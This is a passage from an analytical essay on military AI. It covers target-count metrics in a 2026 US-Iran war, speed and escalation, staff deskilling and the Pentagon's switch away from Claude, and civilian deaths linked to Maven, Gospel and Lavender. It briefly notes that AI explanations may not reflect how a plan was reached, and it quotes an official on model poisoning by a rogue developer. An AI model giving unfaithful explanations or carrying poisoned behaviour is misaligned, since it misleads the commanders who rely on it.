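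Hill and Blair reason that advanced AI can explore strategies without relying on human habits or precedents, so its most original plans will be the hardest for humans to understand. Its explanations may not help, since they may not reflect how it reached the plan. The commander must then either risk lives on a plan that looks wrong or reject it and perhaps lose to an enemy that trusts its own AI.

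These examples may make the dilemma look more common than it is. Grant is famous because his plan worked, and essays about genius are less likely to mention generals who cut their own supply lines and lost their armies. Sherman also knew Grant and could judge him by his record. Go is a poor guide to war because its rules never change and a program can play millions of practice games. Even in Go, a program's strong play can hide weaknesses. Hunter and Bowen cite a 2023 news report about a human who beat a Go program.

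Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AI systems analyse the same problem. They borrow the idea from artillery crews, who fire only when separate calculations agree. The plan goes to the commander if the systems agree, and otherwise people investigate why they differ.

This could catch some errors, but only if the systems are independent. If three systems each make a particular mistake 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will make it together once in 1,000 cases. If they all read the same outdated database, as they might have done before the Minab strike, they could easily all be wrong.

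Requiring the systems to agree would also tend to eliminate the brilliant plans that create the dilemma. If each of the three systems independently has a 20 per cent chance of finding a plan like Grant's, the chance that all three find it is 0.8 per cent. It would make more sense to have one system propose a plan and the others check it for flaws.

A commander can also judge a plan without knowing why it should work. Sherman could see what would happen to the army if Grant's plan failed. A staff could work out the worst case, look for a small, reversible first step, and decide in advance what would show the plan was failing.

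A plan that nobody understands is harder to accept at the strategic level. A government has to explain the war to voters and allies, and may change its aims halfway through. Leaders who don't know why a plan works won't know which parts they can safely change.

### Counting targets

In practice, AI may affect strategy more by changing which information leaders see than by giving strategic advice, the main subject of the theories above. Suppose a government wants to force an enemy to negotiate. No sensor can measure the enemy's willingness to negotiate, so the staff looks for something it can measure, such as the number of missile sites destroyed. Software finds the sites, ranks them and displays how many are left. Because the number improves every day, it goes into each briefing, and leaders come to treat it as progress towards negotiation.

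People making reasonable decisions can still wrongly assume that the enemy becomes more willing to negotiate with each missile site it loses. Destroying the sites may be useful, and the count may be accurate, but the enemy may instead become angrier or find a way to fight without them. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* similarly warns that oversimplifying reality increases the risk of wrong predictions.

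The Iran war fits this pattern fairly well. The first day's attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American forces kept striking at a rapid pace for weeks. But by August, two major diplomatic efforts had produced only temporary pauses, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). Much of the conflict had moved to the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that ships use to carry oil out of the Persian Gulf.

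In July, American forces bombed targets around the Strait of Hormuz for two weeks. Admiral Cooper then recommended that they stop, according to an Axios report summarised in Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026). He said that the strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but that most of the campaign's targets were gone. Trump paused the bombing that Friday. Talks led by Oman and a shortage of air-defence interceptors also influenced the decision.

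Cooper was referring to the targets chosen for the two-week campaign, though some accounts make it sound as if the United States had nothing left to bomb in Iran. About 20 per cent of the targets from the main campaign, Operation Epic Fury, remained. By that measure the main campaign was about 80 per cent complete, but in late September negotiators were still discussing how to get Iran to reopen the strait in return for an end to the American blockade (*US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, The Straits Times, 2026).

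The war was still unresolved in late November. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Iran was attacking American forces and the few oil tankers still using the strait. Trump and Vice President JD Vance had acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's losses in the midterm elections. A count of targets does not include the continuing attacks or the election losses.

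In early December, Cooper told his staff to develop several theories of what the White House might consider a victory and what it would take to achieve it. Political Wire's *U.S. Military Confused Over Trump's Iran Strategy* (2026) quotes a CNN report in which officials involved in planning say the enemy seems no closer to giving in. The Jerusalem Post's *US military struggles to define victory over Tehran* attributes the phrase "glaring lack of strategy" to American officials, but the CNN passage that Political Wire quotes attributes that judgement to critics.

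### An older habit

AI would be responsible for this outcome if the war would have gone better without it. A slower campaign might have left more time for diplomacy but might also have left Iran with more missiles. There is no evidence that the White House would have defined its aims more clearly if Central Command had planned its strikes by hand.

Measuring war by output is also much older than Maven. In Vietnam, American commanders reported the number of enemy dead as a sign of progress. O'Connor compares Cooper's shortage of targets with remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and by Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. In each of these wars, the United States had far more firepower than its enemy, but its objectives shifted. The 1991 Gulf War also involved heavy bombing but ended quickly. Its main aim, driving Iraq out of Kuwait, was narrow enough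 that everyone could tell when it had been achieved.

O'Connor's headline therefore gives AI too much of the blame. The article is more careful, reporting that former officials think the systems largely did what their designers intended.

AI may still have made the old habit worse. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A staff that can find targets faster can keep producing impressive numbers for longer before anyone has to ask what purpose they serve. Showing that this happened would require evidence of what leaders saw and discussed in their briefings.

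Cooper's advice in July is evidence against a simple version of this theory, in which the software destroys a commander's judgement. His headquarters probably used AI more heavily than any other in the war, yet he recognised that more limited strikes would serve no purpose unless the president decided to resume major combat. But a theatre commander can only advise a president on aims, and Cooper was still trying to find out what the aim was more than four months later.

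Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted in 2020 that AI could make wars longer and less decisive, because enemies would avoid its strengths and attack the judgement and political unity of the side that used it. Iran's pressure on shipping looks like an example, though Iran borders the Strait of Hormuz and would have had good reasons to threaten shipping even if the United States had used no AI.

### When speed helps

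Many arguments for military AI rely on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an idea from the American fighter pilot John Boyd. If one side goes through these steps faster, it can act before the other has understood the situation.

This is an advantage when the opportunity will soon disappear. Whether to wait depends on how much harm a delay would do and what it might reveal. Suppose a missile launcher will drive away in ten minutes, and losing it would do 5 points of harm on some scale. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is a civilian lorry, which a further check would reveal. Striking a lorry would do 40 points of harm. The expected harm from striking at once is 2 points, so striking is better than waiting. If the chance of a mistake is 15 per cent, the expected harm rises to 6 points and waiting is better.

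Decisions about going to war usually favour waiting much more strongly than decisions about a single strike. If a mistaken invasion would do 1,000 points of harm, an extra week of debate with a 1 per cent chance of revealing the mistake is worth 10 points. Skipping that week is justified only if the delay would do more than 10 points of harm. An invasion is also much harder to stop once it has begun, because troops are already in danger and leaders have staked their reputations on it.

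Faster staff work can give leaders more time to think, provided they do not use all the saved time to act sooner. But software can also put pressure on people who formally remain in control. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, an officer is still trying to understand two alerts when a planning system, unprompted, drafts strike orders, reassigns air defences and fills in a NATO notification. She can reject all of this, but she now needs a reason to stop a nearly ready response, when she should be deciding whether there is reason to start one.

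Leaders do not always give in to this pressure. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan. The leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and questioned the system's logic, which slowed their decisions. Hill and Blair see this as a problem for a military that needs speed, but hesitation may have been the right response to a decision that could start a war with China.

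Speed is also less useful against an enemy that can wait. Cooper said early in the war that AI helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react, but Iran did not have to react quickly to keep ships out of the strait. It could survive the bombing and let the economic and political damage build up. Pfaff argues that the advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy, not simply deciding faster. By that standard, an army is slow if it takes months to notice that its strategy has failed, even if it strikes 300 targets a day.

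The advantage may also disappear when both sides speed up. Two rivals might each need six hours to prepare an attack. If one side's sensors falsely indicate that the other is preparing to strike, its leaders have time to spend two hours checking through diplomats. If AI cuts preparation to one hour on both sides, neither gains on the other, but the check now takes longer than preparing an attack. Each government may then feel that it has to act on an unconfirmed alarm, and neither can safely slow down alone.

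Erskine and Miller fear this kind of unintended escalation. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that AI will generally speed up war in this way, because they expect organisations to struggle over the growing number of judgements. The two views may apply to different parts of a war, since in Iran the strikes were extremely fast but the political outcome was very slow.

The danger is greatest early in a crisis, when each side fears losing its forces to a surprise attack. A country whose forces could survive such an attack has less reason to act on an unconfirmed alarm, so its leaders can wait two hours for the diplomats even if the other side could attack in one.

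## Would commanders become unable to work without it?

A headquarters that uses AI to work faster may still have to fight without it, for an hour or for months. Its staff would probably become slower and worse at planning, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. The closest studies are of doctors, and their results conflict. The most useful military case is the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, which took about seven months and forced some staff to go back to working by hand.

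An officer can depend on a tool without trusting it, and dependence is a matter of degree. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who says that work that takes four hours on government systems, where the AI tools can do less, takes 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official can do the job either way, but a commander who needs the result within an hour will get it only with the better tool.

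### How a headquarters comes to depend on software

Skills fade without practice, and younger officers may never learn them. *Transcending weapon systems*, an article by Klaus on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that command staffs could lose the ability to plan and assess intelligence reports by hand, which they would need if the system failed. The article argues this but does not measure it. The loss could take years to appear, because today's colonels learned to plan before Maven existed. Testing their headquarters now might reveal little harm, even if the captains who will replace them have never war-gamed a plan on paper.

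A headquarters can also become dependent on the software by cutting staff. If 20 soldiers can match a cell of more than 2,000, as the 18th Airborne Corps exercises suggested, an army will be tempted to post the others elsewhere. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the 20 works 12 hours a day and needs ten minutes per target with the software and two hours without it. Together they can process 1,440 targets a day with the software but only 120 without it, even if they have all kept their manual skills.

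Procedures can require the software even where people could manage without it. Marine units now have to report through Maven, which has also replaced several older systems, so a staff that loses Maven may have no older system to go back to. Another official told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted to force them to learn a new skill, but the rule also means they get no practice at finishing a product without AI.

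The pace of work can have the same effect. Klaus expects that staff will hesitate to slow down and check results once colleagues are used to quick answers. Aircrews, tanker flights and ammunition deliveries would also follow the faster schedule, so a headquarters that slowed down would hold up everyone else.

An armed force may depend on a company it does not control. The company can disagree with the government about how the military may use its product, as Anthropic did, or fall behind its competitors.

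### Doctors who worked without their AI

The most direct evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. They compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

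*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one growth. The Polish study counted precancerous growths and cancers, while the Norwegian study counted any polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

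| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, experienced doctors** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| **Norway, experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Norway, inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' detection rate without the software fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. The number of advanced growths found per examination barely changed.

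AI may not explain the whole fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme during the study, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The rate was also lower with AI than before its introduction, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered both later rates. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

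In Norway, neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before having it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. But the inexperienced doctors in Norway had about 17 months of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group found more growths while they had the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final results were almost the same as at the start. They learned little from using the software, which is a bad sign for junior officers who learn to plan with AI.

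Little other research exists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

These results apply best to analysts who search drone video, since they also look for objects that software marks on a screen. They apply less well to planning a campaign, which is a team task and differs each time. A headquarters could lose more skill than the doctors did, because the doctors regularly worked without AI and examined enough patients to recover quickly. A staff might use Maven every day but plan a major operation only once a year. But officers whose software fails during an attack would presumably concentrate harder than a doctor on a routine day.

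### What the software adds, and what checking it requires

A staff that loses a useful tool will usually do worse immediately, before any of its skills have had time to fade. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74 per cent of people without it.

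People working with AI did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both only when people alone were better than the AI. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but people with AI reached 90 per cent. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

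If so, fading skills would do harm even while the tool is working, because an officer who can no longer write a good plan may not recognise a bad one. The experiments are only weak evidence for this, because they compared different tasks and did not follow people as their skills declined.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report a newer analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, which found a similar pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The analysis does not establish how AI affects people's skills over time. The Air Force's DASH experiments don't show this for military crews either, because they compared crews with and without new software but did not remove the software after months of use.

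### Losing the tool during a war

Jamming can cut the links between sensors, headquarters and units. The map may still show each unit where it last reported, so officers need to see how old each symbol is and collect new reports by voice radio or courier. They will get far fewer reports this way, so somebody has to decide which units to ask first.

A cyberattack could shut down the system. The disruption would be wider than it once was, because a headquarters that keeps its map, target list and damage reports on one platform could lose all three at once.

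Corrupted data is probably more dangerous than a shutdown, because officers who know the map has failed will start calling units but may carry on as usual if it is merely wrong. The model can be corrupted too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to hallucinate on purpose (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). As a simple precaution, two or three officers could plot incoming reports by hand and compare their map with the software's every few hours. This would catch some errors and keep a few people in practice.

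The withdrawal of a tool by its supplier, or by the government, usually comes with more warning but can last much longer.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In late 2024, Claude became the first language model the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks, and until early 2026 it was the only one publicly known to run there. After American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic has described the question as routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to their access to Claude. Michael said on a podcast that he had wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next such operation. He raised this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and Ma reports that the Pentagon's leaders then realised how much they depended on one supplier.

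Anthropic and the Pentagon were also negotiating how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. According to Digital Journal's *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026), the conflict came into the open in February, when Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand to drop these limits. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in military work.

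Hegseth used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief, so two courts heard the case.

| Law | Court | Rulings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocked the designation provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August |
| Title 41, section 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Declined to pause the designation on 8 April; upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |

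In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon may reject Claude because of Anthropic's terms but may not punish the company with a wider blacklisting (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

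The outcome of the court case will matter less to commanders than to Anthropic, since even Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. The Pentagon had stopped by early October, according to a BBC report published in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Predictions of how long the change would take varied widely. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping models was simple. Sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) expected the military to wait three months or longer for a comparable tool on classified networks. The head of one contractor told Reuters (carried by Air Force Times, 2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent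 of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". Maven's switch therefore took no more than four or five months.

The work was still disruptive. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven that relied on Claude. An official said that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel, and others delayed switching because they did not want to lose the automated tasks they had built. Michael later said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. In March, a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither was neutral, since Michael had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and the contractor considered Claude the best model. Without published tests from before and after the switch, it is unclear whether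 the advice got better or worse.

The switch was also made under fairly easy conditions, because the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war while it prepared the replacements. If Claude had stopped working on the first day of the war, staffs would have had no approved substitute on their classified networks.

Changing models can make even experienced users less reliable for a while. Lauren Kahn, who worked on the aircraft-identification experiments, told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of automation bias early in the transition. Users had learned which of Claude's answers to check, but a new model makes different mistakes.

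The Pentagon's main remedy is to use several suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports the addition of two more suppliers' models to the Pentagon's general-purpose AI site. Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace a model whose maker falls behind or objects to its use. But staffs may depend on language models as much as before, and Maven still comes from a single company, Palantir.

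### Maps, radios and satellite navigation

Armies have always depended on tools. Few generals today could direct a corps without maps or radio, and nobody considers them incompetent for it. Practising an obsolete skill also takes time away from practising useful ones. On this view, an army needs reliable equipment and good backups more than it needs officers who can work without the equipment.

The comparison with older tools works well for the parts of Maven that gather reports onto one map. Officers who lose those parts have less information but can still judge what they have. Older tools can also mislead users without warning, since an enemy can broadcast false signals that make a satellite receiver display the wrong position.

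The comparison with satellite navigation is weaker for software that proposes targets or writes plans. A driver who can't navigate by the stars can still check satellite navigation against road signs, but checking a plan requires much of the skill needed to write one. A staff that loses this skill can no longer work without the software or supervise it. Backups are also harder to arrange. An army can print maps before a war and store them for years, but a stored copy of a language model would still need computers, current data and people who know its faults.

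NATO's European members now depend on an American company for Maven, much as European governments relied on GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Those governments built their own system, Galileo, partly to avoid that reliance.

### Practising without it

Klaus cites the military principle "train as you fight". Staffs that will fight with Maven should therefore practise with it, but also without it, because it will sometimes fail. Most publicly reported training is practice with it. The Army is adding Maven to its main course for mid-career officers, and in July a Pentagon team taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. But the Army still treats its seven-step planning method as the main process for division staffs, which should preserve some manual skill. Public accounts don't show how often headquarters switch Maven off during exercises.

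Armed forces have revived older skills before. In 2015, years after dropping the subject, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation.

Trainers could switch off the planning software without warning, halfway through a plan, and time how long the staff takes to issue workable orders. In another exercise, they could leave it running with a few false unit positions and time how long the staff takes to notice the errors. Repeating both exercises with the same headquarters a year later would give a rough measure of whether its skills were fading.

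Practice would not solve the other problems. In the earlier example, a perfectly trained cell of 20 could still process only 120 targets a day by hand. The commander would need to keep more trained people in reserve or decide in advance which work to drop. A second supplier would help in an emergency only if its model already had security approval and the staff had tried it.

In an article on decisions to use force, Heng suggests that education, routine challenges to assumptions, and institutions such as intelligence-sharing partnerships could reduce the loss of skill. If one country's system fails, an ally may also still have a usable picture of the situation, provided its analysts use different software and the two countries do not share a platform.

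An army can also accept more dependence on AI if it is able to pause its operations when the system fails. The United States paused its strikes around the Strait of Hormuz in July for other reasons, and could probably have done the same if Maven had failed. A country under invasion cannot pause, so its staffs need manual skills more, although they have the least time to practise them.

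## Do people still die in wars run with AI support?

People still die in large numbers in wars run with AI support. American forces relied on Maven in the first 40 days of the Iran war, and the lowest of the main counts for that period is about 3,500 dead in Iran, nearly half of them civilians. AI could save civilians if it reduced the harm from each strike by more than it increased the number of strikes, but no public record shows this happening in any war. AI tools can help a force's own soldiers fight from a safe distance, but they also make the other side's soldiers easier to find and kill.

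### How safer strikes can kill more people

A simple model separates the number of strikes from their accuracy. Count a strike as mistaken if it kills civilians whom the staff did not expect to kill, either because the target was wrong or because nobody noticed the people near it. Then:

deaths from mistaken strikes = number of strikes × error rate × deaths per error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headquarters without AI makes 100 strikes, 4 per cent of them are mistaken, and each mistake kills five civilians. Mistakes kill 20 civilians in total. If AI halves the error rate to 2 per cent but the headquarters makes 300 strikes, mistakes kill 30.

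If the number of strikes triples, total deaths from errors stay the same only if the error rate multiplied by the deaths per error falls to a third of its old value. If each error still kills five people, the error rate has to fall from 4 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

Correct strikes kill civilians too, because commanders sometimes attack a military target knowing that people nearby will probably die. Suppose they accept an average of one such death for every two correct strikes.

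| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 300 |
| Mistaken strikes | 4 | 6 |
| Deaths from mistakes, at 5 each | 20 | 30 |
| Accepted deaths, at 0.5 per correct strike | 48 | 147 |
| **Total civilian deaths** | **68** | **177** |

In this example, better accuracy can't make up for the extra strikes. Even if the software never made a mistake, 300 strikes would kill 150 civilians. To get back to 68 deaths with a 2 per cent error rate, commanders would have to limit civilian deaths to about one for every eight correct strikes, instead of one for every two.

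For enemy soldiers, better accuracy usually means more deaths, since killing them is often the purpose of the strike.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, that American special forces there began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

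Strikes rose 2.4-fold and civilian deaths 3.2-fold. Civilian deaths per strike therefore rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, though they should have fallen if the case for AI were right.

But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes would probably have increased both the number of strikes and the harm per strike even without any software. The numbers are also small enough that a few very deadly strikes could change the result.

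Shabibi (2026) concludes in The Intercept's version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is right, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was aimed at Baghdadi's compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor told NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

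If the survivor's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to treat it as a threat. Without the software, the men might have driven past unnoticed. Better detection can increase civilian deaths if the people using it don't also get better at telling who is dangerous.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's two best-known targeting tools are the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel searches surveillance data mainly for buildings and other structures that the enemy may be using. It recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender flags people it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

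The Gospel addressed a shortage of targets in Gaza, where Israel's air force had run out of them in 2014 and again in 2021. Aviv Kohavi, who led Israel's armed forces until early 2023, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the directorate that uses the Gospel produced 100 a day once the 2021 war began. But only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel itself. Israel said it had hit more than 22,000 targets in the next war by December 2023.

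The Jewish Institute for National Security of America reviewed the 2021 war and found a gap in the Gospel's training data. The data included examples of targets but not of places that analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had discarded those records. A model trained this way may be bad at recognising harmless buildings. It is unclear whether Israel fixed the problem before the war that began in 2023.

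Most of what is known about how officers used Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men at one point, and that the military approved its wide use after a sample check found it 90 per cent accurate. If the same rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 men were wrongly listed.

One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human". Israel's military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists. It describes the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and says analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an officer under pressure may spend only 20 seconds on the independent examination that a directive requires. Neither the officers nor the military have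 given figures for how often reviewers rejected a name.

The limits commanders set on civilian deaths probably mattered as much as the software. Two of the officers said they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant in the first weeks of the war. Some said the military preferred to bomb such men at home, often with unguided bombs. Israel says it follows the rule of proportionality, which weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. In the model, deaths within a commander's limit count as accepted deaths, so they would have occurred even if every name on Lavender's list had been correct.

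The software was still connected to the limits on attacks. An official who had worked on earlier Gaza operations told The Guardian that the military had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members. Analysts need a long time to find thousands of such men by hand, so a tool that lists them quickly makes it practical to attack them. Israel also used an algorithm that estimated how many civilians remained in a building and showed the result as green, yellow or red. The same estimate could lead a cautious commander to wait and a less cautious one to attack.

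Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of November 2025. In January 2025, when the ministry's total was about 47,000, Israel's military said it had killed nearly 20,000 fighters. If both figures are right, more than half of the dead by then were civilians.

### Who died in the Iran war

The death counts for the first 40 days of the Iran war, from 28 February to 8 April 2026, differ mainly in their figures for soldiers. HRANA, the news agency of the group Human Rights Activists in Iran, published *Between Missiles and Repression* and requires at least two independent sources for each incident. Hengaw, another Iranian human rights organisation, published *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026). A third count, from an Iranian government foundation, appears in a report by Iran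 Human Rights.

| Source | Total killed in Iran | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRANA | At least 3,636 | 1,701 | 1,221, with 714 people unclassified |
| Iranian government foundation | 3,468 | About 1,560 (45%) | Up to about 1,910 |
| Hengaw | At least 7,650 | 1,030 | 6,620 |

The counts differ more on military deaths, where the highest figure is more than five times the lowest, than on civilian deaths, where it is 1.7 times the lowest. HRANA says its military count mainly covers senior officers and personnel who were in cities, so it probably misses many soldiers who died at remote bases. Hengaw accuses the Iranian authorities of concealing military losses. Hengaw's civilian figure may be low partly because it had confirmed the identities of only 48 pupils from the Minab school, where officials reported 120 dead.

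In November an Iranian official said the June 2025 and 2026 wars had killed nearly 7,200 people, including 623 children, according to Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026). Iran had earlier counted about 1,060 deaths in the 2025 war. The new total is almost 2,700 higher than the earlier figures for the two wars combined, either because people died after April or because officials revised their count.

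People kept dying after April. Iran's health minister reported that American strikes killed 18 people and wounded 108 in one night in September. The Iranian Red Crescent reported four dead and 67 wounded at a wedding (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026, *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*).

American losses were far lower. By October the Pentagon had listed almost 900 Americans killed or wounded, including 21 dead, according to *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death* (Turse, 2026). The Pentagon took six months to count one of the 21, an officer who died in Kuwait in March. The Americans fought mainly with aircraft and missiles, which would have kept most of their soldiers out of danger with or without Maven.

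HRANA documented 12,798 American and Israeli attacks in Iran, and about one civilian death for every 7.5 attacks. That rate is much lower than the one in Somalia, but it isn't evidence that AI had improved, because HRANA's lists of attacks and deaths are both incomplete and many of the attacks hit military bases and missile sites rather than vehicles or villages.

### Ukraine and the worldwide count

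Ukrainian headquarters have used Delta for years and Russia has its own reconnaissance software, but the war between them was still the world's deadliest in 2025. *UCDP* (2026), a summary from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, reports at least 94,700 deaths in it that year, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths worldwide. UN monitors verified roughly 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025. Even if the true civilian figure was several times higher, most of the dead were soldiers.

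Better information on both sides doesn't necessarily make the front safer. A soldier who leaves a trench is in more danger if the enemy can spot the movement and order a drone strike within minutes. Armies respond by spreading out and hiding, which saves some lives. It is impossible to tell from the death toll alone which effect is larger.

Estimates of deaths from all organised violence in 2025 are fairly close. Uppsala's total is about 244,600. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports more than 240,000 in an article on data from ACLED, a separate monitoring group. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, also uses Uppsala's data but reports more than 255,000, probably because of a different version of the data or a different way of counting.

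About 76,500 of the deaths in Uppsala's total, or 31 per cent, came from one-sided violence, in which governments or armed groups deliberately kill civilians. The number was high mainly because of the massacres after a paramilitary force captured El Fasher, in Sudan. Software that identifies civilians more accurately would not have helped the victims, because the killers were not trying to spare them.

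### Why no war isolates the effect of AI

Researchers would need to compare similar strikes with and without the software, under the same rules and in the same place, to measure how AI affects casualties. None of these wars allows that comparison. In Gaza, AI tools spread while limits on civilian deaths were loosened, in a crowded territory where Hamas fought from tunnels beneath the population. In Ukraine, artillery, drones and infantry assaults all affect the death toll. In Iran, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, so researchers have hardly any strikes without it to compare.

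The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outside monitors such as Airwars can count the dead but usually can't tell what part the software played. Palantir says its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the American military has not published any records that support this.

### How civilians die by mistake

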